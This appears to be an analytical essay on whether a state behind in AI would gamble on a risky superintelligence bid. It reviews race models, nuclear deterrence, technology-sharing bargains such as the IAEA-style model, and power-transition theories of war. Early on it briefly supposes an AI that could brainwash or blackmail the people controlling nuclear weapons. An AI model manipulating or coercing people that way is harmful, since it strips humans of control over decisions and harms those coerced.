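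- **Stopping missiles.** Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and a large number of them, mixed with decoys, could overwhelm the defense. A state can also deliver a bomb without a missile. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses, and smugglers who can bring in drugs could bring in a small nuclear device.
- **Breaking into command systems.** States can isolate these systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now and authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper.

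These countermeasures take time to build. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against nuclear forces as deployed today, and that the effort to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. His argument is therefore much more convincing about a rival that grows steadily richer than about one that acquires superintelligence within months. A trailing state should rely on it heavily if it expects ordinary competition, but more cautiously if it expects its rival to make a bid for superintelligence.

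Leaders may also misjudge how safe they are. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Miles Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent. If that belief were mistaken, it would also make the fallback look worse than it is and a bid for superintelligence look better.

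A state with a secure nuclear deterrent can still lose a lot. Fearon expects that the first states to make good use of AI on the battlefield may be able to seize or hold marginal territory, which a nuclear power would not risk its cities to defend. Nuclear weapons also can't prevent a country from losing its export markets or protect its politics from foreign manipulation. A state without nuclear weapons has to depend on allies.

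For a nuclear power, the fallback should be well above 0 in most futures. The weapons would also protect the state after a failed bid, so they raise L as well as F, which limits their effect on the decision. If both rise by 0.1 and C is 2, the highest tolerable risk falls by about 3 percentage points.

### Catching up without a bid

A trailing state can also improve its fallback by copying its rivals' AI or by making its own chips.

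Copying is easiest when developers allow it. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the model's parameters, so anyone with enough chips can download, run and modify it. Hospitals, factories and armed forces can adopt such a model cheaply, and no foreign supplier can cut them off from a copy they already have. Open-weight models are a good way to close a diffusion gap, since most everyday uses don't require the best model. They help less at the frontier, because developers can withhold their best systems or stop publishing altogether.

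A state can get closer to the frontier through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Forethought notes that a company selling access to its AI gives foreign developers material for this. They can also learn from what a company reveals about its methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power to answer a question. The announcement made similar systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. However, a supplier can block customers it suspects of distillation, and the developer of the copied model is usually already working on its replacement.

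A state could use espionage to get frontier AI without the supplier's cooperation. Stolen weights would give it a frontier model without the cost of training one, and stolen research methods would help it train the next. Forethought considers spies and hackers hard to stop. But theft can provoke retaliation, and the state still needs chips to run the stolen model.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 percent of its progress by copying the leader's discoveries. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as it gets closer. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from a hypothetical scenario and derived the 81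 percent from them, so these numbers don't describe a real country. But the model shows why copying is more useful to a state that wants a tolerable fallback than to one that wants to win, since it can keep a state close behind the leader with little effort but can't put it ahead.

Making chips at home takes much longer. Sytsma uses estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to bring into operation, and a trailing state may first have to develop the manufacturing technology. However, of these remedies, only domestic chips let a state run more AI without a foreign supplier's permission. In a summary of his model, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's can close a gap in capabilities without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure. A state could have an excellent model and still be unable to run it for most of its firms.

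Several of these remedies depend on the leading state tolerating them. If a trailing state openly bid for superintelligence, foreign companies might stop selling it chips and access to models, leaving it fewer ways to recover if the bid failed. That would lower F without changing L, making a bid less attractive.

### Trading restraint for technology

A leading state can use that dependence to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the trailing state gives up the most dangerous research in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

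In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI over many periods. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Even ordinary discoveries are valuable. The states split the benefit of what they both know, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of what only it knows. Any new discovery at the frontier might also be "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits and the loser is harmed in every period.

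Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the trailing state one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader stops sharing or the trailing state starts researching, the bargain ends for good and both states go back to racing. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The trailing state gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both states suffer fewer accidents.

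Money often can't achieve the same thing. If the leader paid the trailing state to stay out of the race, the leader's continuing discoveries would widen the gap, and the trailing state's threat to rejoin would weaken until the leader could safely stop paying. The trailing state can foresee this, so it would rejoin shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying sooner. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the two would never start the deal. A single payment in advance also fails, because the trailing state can take the money and race anyway.

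Sharing technology avoids this problem because the trailing state stays close enough to punish a leader that breaks its promise. Cash can still work if discoveries are rare, because the leader then expects to keep paying for a very long time. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which cash works but sharing does not.

The size of the gap also matters. In one example with high stakes, they measure the gap by how many discoveries the leader is ahead:

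| Gap | Would the trailing state keep the bargain? | Would the leader keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No, because it has a good chance of winning a race | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, because it has little to fear from a race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when winning matters a great deal and ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the trailing state would keep researching however far behind it was. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a trailing state that is far enough behind gives up on its own, so a very wide gap prevents a race. If they are worth too much, no gap makes a bargain possible. High stakes help because they make the leader willing to share in exchange for certainty. In the example, when the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

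Secret research would make any such deal harder to keep. But Stafford and Trager find that sharing can survive even when the leader cannot observe the trailing state's research, if transformative AI is far enough off or accidents would do enough damage. The trailing state then does better to accept the free technology than to spend money on an attempt that will probably fail.

A bargain like this has an unusually strong effect on the decision to gamble. The trailing state would lose the shared technology if it made a bid, so sharing raises L and leaves F unchanged. With a 30 percent chance of winning and C at 2, each 0.1 added to L lowers the tolerable risk by about 11 percentage points, compared with 3 when L and F rise together. If sharing raised the fallback of the mildly declining state in the earlier example from 0.3 to 0.44, that state would have no reason to bid even if superintelligence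 were perfectly safe. The steeply declining state would need an increase from 0.1 to about 0.34, so the states with the strongest motive to gamble also have to be offered the most to dissuade them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest historical parallel. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Those countries objected to being kept permanently inferior and getting nothing in return, and American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within a decade. The final treaty committed its members to the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

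It is unclear how much of this is due to technology sharing. Many countries had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, denies that the United States saw the treaty as such a trade. Some studies also find that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons. Still, the promise of assistance helped persuade countries to sign.

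The trailing state would have to accept more under the AI bargain than non-nuclear states did under the treaty. The nuclear powers already had their weapons in 1968, and other countries knew roughly what it was like to live alongside them. In the model, the trailing state agrees to let its rival reach transformative AI first and then suffers the consequences of having lost. It accepts only because it would probably lose a race as well. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to bring total defeat won't be very reassured by a supply of older discoveries, unless it also trusts its nuclear deterrent or the leader accepts limits of its own. Stafford and Trager's model doesn't include limits on the leader, or the possibility that the leader loses control, which would harm the trailing state even if both sides kept the deal.

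Leading states may not want to share their technology, since doing so makes a rival stronger. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits export controls with defending the democracies' lead in computing power and urges America and its allies "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Withholding chips and technology leaves a trailing state worse off if it does not gamble, which makes a gamble more tempting, but it also reduces the chance that the gamble would succeed, which makes it less tempting.

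## Estimating whether a state that is behind could win

The comparison also needs p, the chance that a state that is behind would reach superintelligence before its rivals if it tried. No such race has finished, so we can't estimate p from past cases. Game theorists have instead built mathematical models of these races. The models can't give a value of p for a real country, but they show what p depends on. Their predictions differ on how a state far behind would act.

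These models treat a state as trailing when its frontier AI is behind, and they include little about AI diffusion. Each side decides how much safety to give up for speed. The modelers then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no side would gain by changing only its own.

Several models represent hostility as *enmity*, e, which runs from 0 (a rival's safe victory is as good as one's own) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster). If a rival's victory means total defeat, an enmity of e corresponds to a C of (1 − e)/e. C is therefore 2 when enmity is one-third, 1 when it is 0.5, and only 0.11 when it is 0.9. The bitter enemies that take terrible risks in these models are thus governments that think loss of control is barely worse than defeat.

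### Cutting corners to get ahead

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the gap is Δ. The trailing team can win only by setting its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking the leader is worth at most s − Δ to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. These values are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to that level, and the trailing team has no reason to undercut it. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50 percent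 risk of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90 percent risk.

The trailing team never wins this race, but it is dangerous because it frightens the leader, especially when the two are almost level. If a team can make up for the largest possible difference in capability by abandoning all safety, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent when enmity is 1 and 42 percent when enmity is 0.5.

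Two assumptions produce this result. Luck plays no part, so a small lead settles everything, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

### Capable but frustrated states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, drops both assumptions. In its model, the race lasts many periods. A state's knowledge of a technology rises by chance through three levels, and at the third level the technology is safe and certain to work. In each period a state can wait or try to use what it has. An attempt may win the race, cause a disaster, or do neither, in which case the race goes on. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build runs more risk than one that uses a version it has had time to understand.

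In the simplified case where a trailing state will certainly lose if it waits, it should try only if its chance of winning is more than C times its chance of causing a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 11 percent, a state with an enmity of 0.6 needs a chance of winning above about 7 percent, and one with an enmity of 0.3 needs a chance above about 26 percent.

In the full model, a trailing state gives up if its technology has little chance of working, however much it hates its rival. It also waits if it can tolerate the rival's victory. It gambles if enmity is high and its older technology has a decent chance of working. Stafford and colleagues call such states "capable but frustrated laggards" and compare them to runners who can still win, but only by leaving the track.

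Under those conditions, a race is more dangerous when one state is behind than when the states are tied. A state that catches up can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and it has a fair chance of winning later without gambling. A state that is still behind may also make the leader more reckless, because winning first can prevent the trailing state from causing a disaster.

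Making the technology safer can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states use their most powerful versions if the risk of each attempt is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the trailing state can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can too. An improvement that cut the risk from 18 to 16 percent would therefore bring the trailing state back into the race.

When there are several equilibria, these results describe the least dangerous, so real states might end up in a more dangerous one. The model also treats research as free and its pace as fixed, so a trailing state can't exhaust its resources by racing, which removes one reason to give up.

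### What a state knows about the gap

A government often doesn't know how far behind it is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies what difference this makes. In its model, states trade safety for performance, as they do in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but better performance makes winning more likely without guaranteeing it. The *decisiveness* of the race determines how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time if decisiveness is 5, and 88 percent of the time if it is 10.

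Races tend to become more decisive as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk so much that the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one. Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because each sacrifice of safety does more to raise the chance of winning.

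When states learn how far apart they are, they compete less if the gap is large and cut corners if it is small. In one set of simulations with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Under secrecy, a weak state knows that it is weak but can hope that its rival is too, so it takes risks it might have avoided if it had known the true gap.

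Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. When it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that a mistaken belief that one is behind can drive a race. It is weaker evidence about gambling, because the Americans mainly spent more money and did not have to accept a technology that might destroy them.

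In one extension, which bears directly on superintelligence, the loser's safety also affects the chance of disaster. This makes the race more dangerous overall, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. However, when enmity is below its maximum, the least capable states become more careful, because they will probably lose anyway and their own recklessness could turn a safe outcome into a disaster.

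### A race between equals

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two identical countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated program. The first to reach AGI gets A, the second gets B, and if either accelerates, both incur a shared cost c. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, with x below one-half. Accelerating while the rival stays at baseline is therefore worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

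If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates regardless of what the other does and both end up worse off than if neither had. With A at 1, B at 0 and x at 0.2, this happens whenever c is below 0.3. If c is higher, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and each country needs to trust the other to remain cautious.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race of many rounds, in which ordinary AI progress yields a return each round until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the net temptation to accelerate counts for only one-ninth as much as the difference in ordinary returns. At 50 percent, the two count equally. A country that earns more from steady development than from a sprint therefore has a reason to be patient if it thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

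Because the model treats the countries as identical, it can't show what a trailing state would do, and the report lists the omission of unequal payoffs as a limitation. The model also combines the benefits of developing AGI with those of adopting it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage to the choices open to the United States and China. In a single round, each sabotages the other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated.

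### A worked example with unequal states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leading and a trailing state that can each race or pause. A pausing state takes every precaution and causes no disaster if it wins. A racing state has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, the risk of disaster is 15 percent. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after reviewing surveys of AI researchers, though the surveys don't give it directly.

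Pausing is not the same as dropping out, since a state that pauses can still get to superintelligence first. If both states make the same choice, the leading state's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the capability gap, σ is the uncertainty of the race, and e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A low σ means that the stronger state almost always wins. Racing while the rival pauses is equivalent to gaining 0.15 in capability, the amount of safety given up.

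The paper's formulas give the following results for a gap of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.1, a C of 2, and a winner-takes-all race, in which losing is worth 0. If both states pause, the trailing state has a 12 percent chance of winning, and its expected value is 0.12. If it races while the leader pauses, the effective gap shrinks to 0.05, and its chance of winning rises to 38 percent. Winning is now worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2, or 0.55, so its expected value is 0.38 × 0.55, or 0.21. Since this is higher than 0.12, the trailing state should race.

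The leading state's expected value falls from 0.88 to 0.51. If it raced too, its chance of winning would return to 88 percent, but there would be a 15 percent risk of disaster whoever won. Its expected value would then be 0.45, so it does better to keep pausing and accept the greater chance of defeat.

The trailing state races against a pausing leader as long as C is below

W × (1 − e^(−B)) × P / (1 − s) − 1

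where s is the safety level of a racing state, B is (1 − s)/σ, and W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes all. The leading state pauses against a racing rival once C is above

s × W × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1

With the numbers above, these thresholds are 3.56 and 1.35. Two similar formulas give each state's best reply when the other does the opposite. Together they divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

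| World | Stable outcome | Values of C at a gap of 0.2 | Values of C at a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.35 | Below 1.59 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the trailing state races | 1.35 to 3.56 | None |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | None | 1.59 to 8.86 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 3.56 | Above 8.86 |

Subversion is the world where a trailing state has the most to gain from a gamble. The leading state slows down because it is winning and fears a disaster, so a moderate rise in fear can improve the trailing state's chance of winning. At a gap of 0.2, if both governments raised C from 1 to 2, the leader would stop racing and the trailing state's chance of winning would rise from 12 to 38 percent. The chance of disaster would still fall, from 15 to about 6 percent. If C reached 4, both states would pause.

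Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from a disaster, C, is rising. They cite expert letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is weak evidence about C. People may worry more because they think a disaster is more likely, not because they think it would be worse. Polls and declarations also don't show what a government would risk to avoid defeat.

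The worked result is also sensitive to the assumed values. If the uncertainty is 0.2 instead of 0.1, racing raises the trailing state's chance of winning from 27 to 44 percent. That increase is too small to justify the danger if C is above 1.57, so the state pauses. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the threshold falls from 3.56 to 2.19. A tolerable defeat makes gambling much less attractive, as in the single-state calculation.

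### Whether the leading state would slow down

A large part of the trailing state's 38 percent comes from the leader's restraint, but a leading state might not hold back while its rival raced.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) implies that the severity of a catastrophe would not affect whether a state deploys now or waits. The cost of catastrophe appears in every state's payoff, so it cancels out when a state compares the two options. This holds only if the risk is the same whether the state deploys or waits. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that pauses and wins removes the danger, so the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal.

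Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two firms over time, and think the results might apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and everyone is in danger whenever the most capable AI is ahead of that knowledge. In what they call the pacing profile, the leader may slow to the speed of safety research and let the follower catch up, after which both advance together. The follower always races until it catches up.

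The result depends on how dangerous racing is. In one numerical example, only racing is stable if the measure of danger is below 0.5, and a permanent race can't be an equilibrium if it is above 1. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and which one occurs depends on the states' expectations. At 0.9, a leader facing a rival that will never slow down gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up. This difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the leader racing. A trailing state that wants the leader to pause therefore has to convince the leader that it will pause in return, which is hard to do while planning a bid for superintelligence.

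Secrecy makes restraint even harder. If each side sees the other's progress only after a delay, one side can cheat and build up a lead before the other reacts. When the danger is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if that delay is short.

A leader's caution may also fail to make the world safer. In Gan's calibration, limiting the leading country's monthly risk lowers that country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance of one if the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader late in the process, so the follower can catch up when AI is already very capable.

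### Why the models disagree about a state far behind

Stafford and colleagues expect a state with no hope of winning to give up. Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply instead that the further behind a state is, the worse a catastrophe has to be to deter it from racing. The threshold for the catastrophe's severity, C, rises from 1.6 at parity toward 4.2 for a state with almost no chance of winning.

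The reason is that racing carries no penalty in the model, and the racer's corner-cutting causes a disaster only if it wins. When a hopeless state races and loses to a pausing leader, it is no worse off for having raced and has endangered nobody. Its decision to race therefore depends only on whether winning would be worthwhile, however unlikely.

But the trailing state gains very little by racing. At a gap of 0.5 and a C of 2, racing raises its expected value from 0.007 to 0.016, so a cost equal to 1 percent of the value of a safe win would make it stay out. At a gap of 0.2, the cost would have to be about 9 percent.

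Changing the other assumption has an even larger effect. The last column below shows the result if an attempt by the trailing state carried a 15 percent risk of disaster whether or not it won, with everything else unchanged. All the figures come from Roussel and colleagues' formulas, or this variation on them, for the case in which the leader pauses.

| Gap | Chance of winning if it pauses | Chance of winning if it races | Races if C is below (original model) | Races if C is below (a losing attempt is also dangerous) |
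|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 62% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 38% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 18% | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 3% | 4.1 | 0.1 |

With this change, the state most willing to race is slightly behind, and a state far behind gives up unless it thinks a catastrophe is barely worse than defeat. In the worked case, racing is worth 0.02 and pausing is worth 0.12. Abraham and colleagues' model would give a similar result if it allowed for unequal countries, because it includes the shared harm whenever either country accelerates, even if the cautious one wins. A country far behind would suffer the full harm for a negligible improvement in its odds of winning.

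In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower races no matter how far behind it is, for the same reasons as the trailing state in Roussel and colleagues' model. Development has no direct cost, and only the most capable AI creates danger, so a follower adds no danger until it catches up with the leader. These assumptions fit a state copying what the leader has already built reasonably well, but they are a poor fit for a superintelligence bid, in which the state has to overtake the leader with untested systems.

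Which assumption suits superintelligence better depends on how far behind the state is. A bid has a downside, since F is usually below L, but it is less clear whether a losing attempt is dangerous. A program that never gets near superintelligence probably can't cause a global loss of control. One that finishes a few weeks after its rival could, unless the winner stops it in time. Stafford and colleagues' account is therefore likely to be closer to the truth for a state far behind, mainly because of the expense, while for a state close behind, a losing attempt is a serious danger in its own right.

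### The most dangerous gap

Armstrong and colleagues found that a near tie is the most dangerous position if a small lead decides the race and only the winner can cause a disaster. Roussel and colleagues' model gives mostly the same result. With C at 2 and the other numbers unchanged, the states may race or pause at gaps below about 0.03, depending on trust. At gaps between about 0.03 and 0.17, both race, and the chance of disaster is 15 percent. Beyond 0.17, the leader pauses. The trailing state still races, but it wins so rarely that the risk drops to 3 percent at a gap of 0.3 and 0.4 percent at 0.5.

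A moderate gap is worse than a tie if losing attempts can also cause disasters, the trailing state is very hostile, and its inferior technology might still work. Under those conditions, a large gap is also worse than a small one in a version of Stafford and colleagues' model where no level of knowledge is perfectly safe. A wide gap is safest if the trailing state knows how wide it is and has something to lose by trying. If it can't tell how wide the gap is, it may race in the mistaken hope of winning.

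For superintelligence, the gap to worry about is probably one about as large as a state could close by neglecting safety. In Roussel and colleagues' model, neglecting safety is worth 0.15, and when C is 2, the trailing state gains most from racing if the gap is slightly larger than that. An assessor can make the same comparison in months, by estimating how far behind the state is and how much time it would save by skipping precautions.

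Skipping safety precautions may save less time than officials imagine. Gan assumes that a laboratory going at full speed devotes half of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and that quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles its pace. Moving the entire safety share into capability research would then speed up progress by about 5 percent, saving less than a month over 18 months of development, which wouldn't close a six-month gap. Canceling long tests or abandoning a planned pause could save much more, but only if the leading state is taking such precautions itself.

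The estimate of p should therefore be low for a state well behind a leader that is still moving at full speed, and it should rise sharply if the leader slows down. With C at 2, the mildly declining state from the earlier example should never bid if its chance of success is 12 percent, but it could tolerate a risk of 18 percent if its chance were 38 percent. For the steeply declining state, the same increase in p raises the tolerable risk from 18 to 27 percent. These figures don't account for how people behave under pressure, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that players who are losing take more risks.

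## Judging whether waiting makes the gamble worse

A trailing state that would do badly by bidding for superintelligence today might do better in five years, with more chips and safer methods. But by then the leading state might be too far ahead to catch. Its government therefore has to compare bidding now, bidding later, and never bidding.

Political scientists face a similar question when they study why shifts in power lead to war. They agree that states respond to the power they expect to have as well as the power they have now, but they disagree about which state is likely to act.

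### Who acts when power shifts

A. F. K. Organski founded power-transition theory with *World Politics* (1958). He argued that peace is safest when one satisfied state is much stronger than all the others, and that war becomes likely when a growing challenger that resents the existing order becomes about as strong as the dominant state. He expected the challenger to start the war. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), also traced great wars to uneven growth, but he thought either side might start one. The rising state may fight to change rules that no longer reflect its strength, and the dominant state may fight to stop the rise while it still can.

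In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland disagrees with Organski. He argues that a rising state has good reason to wait because it will be stronger later, and that the dangerous state is a dominant military power that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. He adds that if there are only two great powers, even the weaker one may attack when it is declining, because it has only one opponent to beat.

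Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) focuses more on windows of opportunity and vulnerability than on rank. A state has a window of opportunity when its chance to attack successfully is fading, and a window of vulnerability when it is becoming less able to defend itself. Either gives it a reason to act early. Van Evera also thought governments often exaggerate or imagine these windows.

In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that a state is most aggressive when its power has peaked after a fast rise, its growth is slowing, and its rivals are closing in. It has the means to challenge the existing order but no longer expects waiting to improve its position. They think China is such a state.

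Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent found in *Graceful Decline?* (2011) that most great powers in acute relative decline since 1870 cut back their commitments. This is only a partial reply to the peaking argument, because a power whose growth has slowed may still be gaining on its rivals and so may not count as declining. But the argument also requires leaders to believe that the slowdown will last, since a government that expects growth to recover has no reason to hurry.

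| Theory | Who acts | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organski | A dissatisfied challenger that has nearly caught up | A trailing state close behind at the frontier |
| Gilpin | The challenger or the dominant state | Either state |
| Copeland | A dominant military power that expects steep decline | A leading state that expects a rival to overtake it |
| Van Evera | Any state with a closing window | A trailing state about to lose its supply of chips |
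| Brands and Beckley | A risen power whose growth has stalled | A state that was catching up and has stopped |

A state can be behind in AI without declining. If it is catching up, it resembles Copeland's rising power and should usually wait, but it has more reason to hurry if it is falling further behind.

The comparison with war is imperfect, though. Copeland's declining powers can attack because they already have strong armies. A bid for superintelligence depends on a state's position at the AI frontier, where a trailing state is weak by definition, so the state's best chance may have passed before its government starts to worry.

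### Why the stronger side's promises fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so a declining state and its rising rival should both prefer a bargain. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives the example of a country with an 80 percent chance of winning a war. Its opponent could hand over 80 percent of the expected spoils, and both would avoid the damage of fighting.

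In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained that such a bargain can fail when power is shifting, because the rising state can't credibly promise to keep its side of the deal once it is stronger. Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), stressing that the shift has to be large and rapid. On this account, the declining state is the one that attacks, whether it is ahead or behind.

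In a small example of the problem, two states, A and B, are dividing a territory that yields 1 in each of two periods. A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 20 percent chance in the second. The winner keeps the territory from then on, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

If A fights at once, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.5. If it waits, B can offer it at most the whole yield in the first period, which is 1. In the second period, B could get 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, by fighting, so it will leave A at most 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.3 to A, so A attacks.

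Both sides would do better with a deal that gave A 1.6 and B 0.4 than with war, from which B expects only 0.3. But B would have to accept 0.4 in the second period when it could take 0.7, and A knows that B wouldn't accept it. A slower shift would remove this problem. If A's chance of victory fell only to 70 percent, A could secure at least 0.6 in the second period by threatening to fight. Together with the first period's yield, A would get at least 1.6, which is better than war.

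For AI, A is the state that is losing ground and B is the state approaching superintelligence. If B gained a decisive advantage, no other country could punish it for breaking its promises, including those made years before. Delaney points out that other states would find a rival's superintelligence quite attractive if they could hold the rival to its promises, since it could share enormous wealth with them. They would fear it because nothing would compel the rival to share. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

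The problem is worse the more power would shift. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10 percent, partly because of nuclear deterrence. Neither estimate comes from a formal model. If the reader is right, other states face something closer to the slower shift in the example, and bargaining can work.

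States may also have ways to make a promise believable. Delaney suggests better lie detection, which could show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty, and AI systems that would refuse to help their own government disempower other nations. The second idea would require foreign governments to verify how the system behaves before it became powerful. Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing bargain avoids the difficulty by keeping the gap between the two states constant.

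### What closes and opens a window in AI

Chip controls gradually reduce a state's ability to compete in AI. A state that bought advanced chips before its supplier cut it off still has them, but they age while the leading state installs new ones. The restricted state's computing power relative to the leader's is therefore greatest soon after the controls begin. The controls lower its chance of winning in the long run, but for a year or two they may strengthen the case for using its chips before those chips become obsolete.

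Domestic chip production can improve a state's chance of winning later, but a new factory takes years to build, and a rival may finish first. An assessor can account for this by multiplying the state's later chance of winning by the probability that the race is still open. Suppose a state has a 12 percent chance of winning now and would have a 30 percent chance once its factories were running. Waiting gives it the better overall chance if the probability that nobody has won by then is above 40 percent.

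Cheaper training has a less certain effect. It helps a state whose main problem is a shortage of chips, but the leading state can use the same methods on a larger stock. It gives the state that is behind an opportunity only if extra computing power brings diminishing returns, or if the leading state spends its savings on something other than moving faster. Published advances in safety help more reliably. They reduce the risk of losing control for any state that tries to build superintelligence, and a state that waits can use them without doing the research itself.

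The chance to act could disappear fastest if a rival automated its AI research, because an intelligence recursion might turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Delaney thinks a takeoff of that length would probably give China time to notice and respond, unless an algorithmic breakthrough caused a sudden jump.

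A trailing state may have time to respond to a rival's recursive self-improvement without having time to catch up. If it was six months behind when the rival began, it would have to start the same process from a weaker position while the gap widened. If it waits for clear evidence that its time to act is running out, it will probably be too late to win a race, though it may still be able to attack.

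A state that acts on weaker evidence may be responding to a window that doesn't exist. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing assessments are often wrong. Satellite images can show a data center but not the programs running inside it. Rivals also have reasons to mislead. Delaney recalls the story that the Soviet Union flew the same planes over a military parade more than once to make its air force look larger.

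In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps regards a long period of ambiguity before AGI as the main source of danger. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable, because states would spend less time guessing. Brundage objects in the same volume that speed itself leads to dangerous shortcuts. Openness matters more than speed for a trailing state, because a faster race gives its government less time to find out whether a supposed window is real.

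### Why uncertainty favors delay

In economics, a *real option* is the opportunity to make an irreversible investment at a time of one's choosing. Uncertainty makes the option more valuable, because its holder can wait for news and invest only if the news is good.

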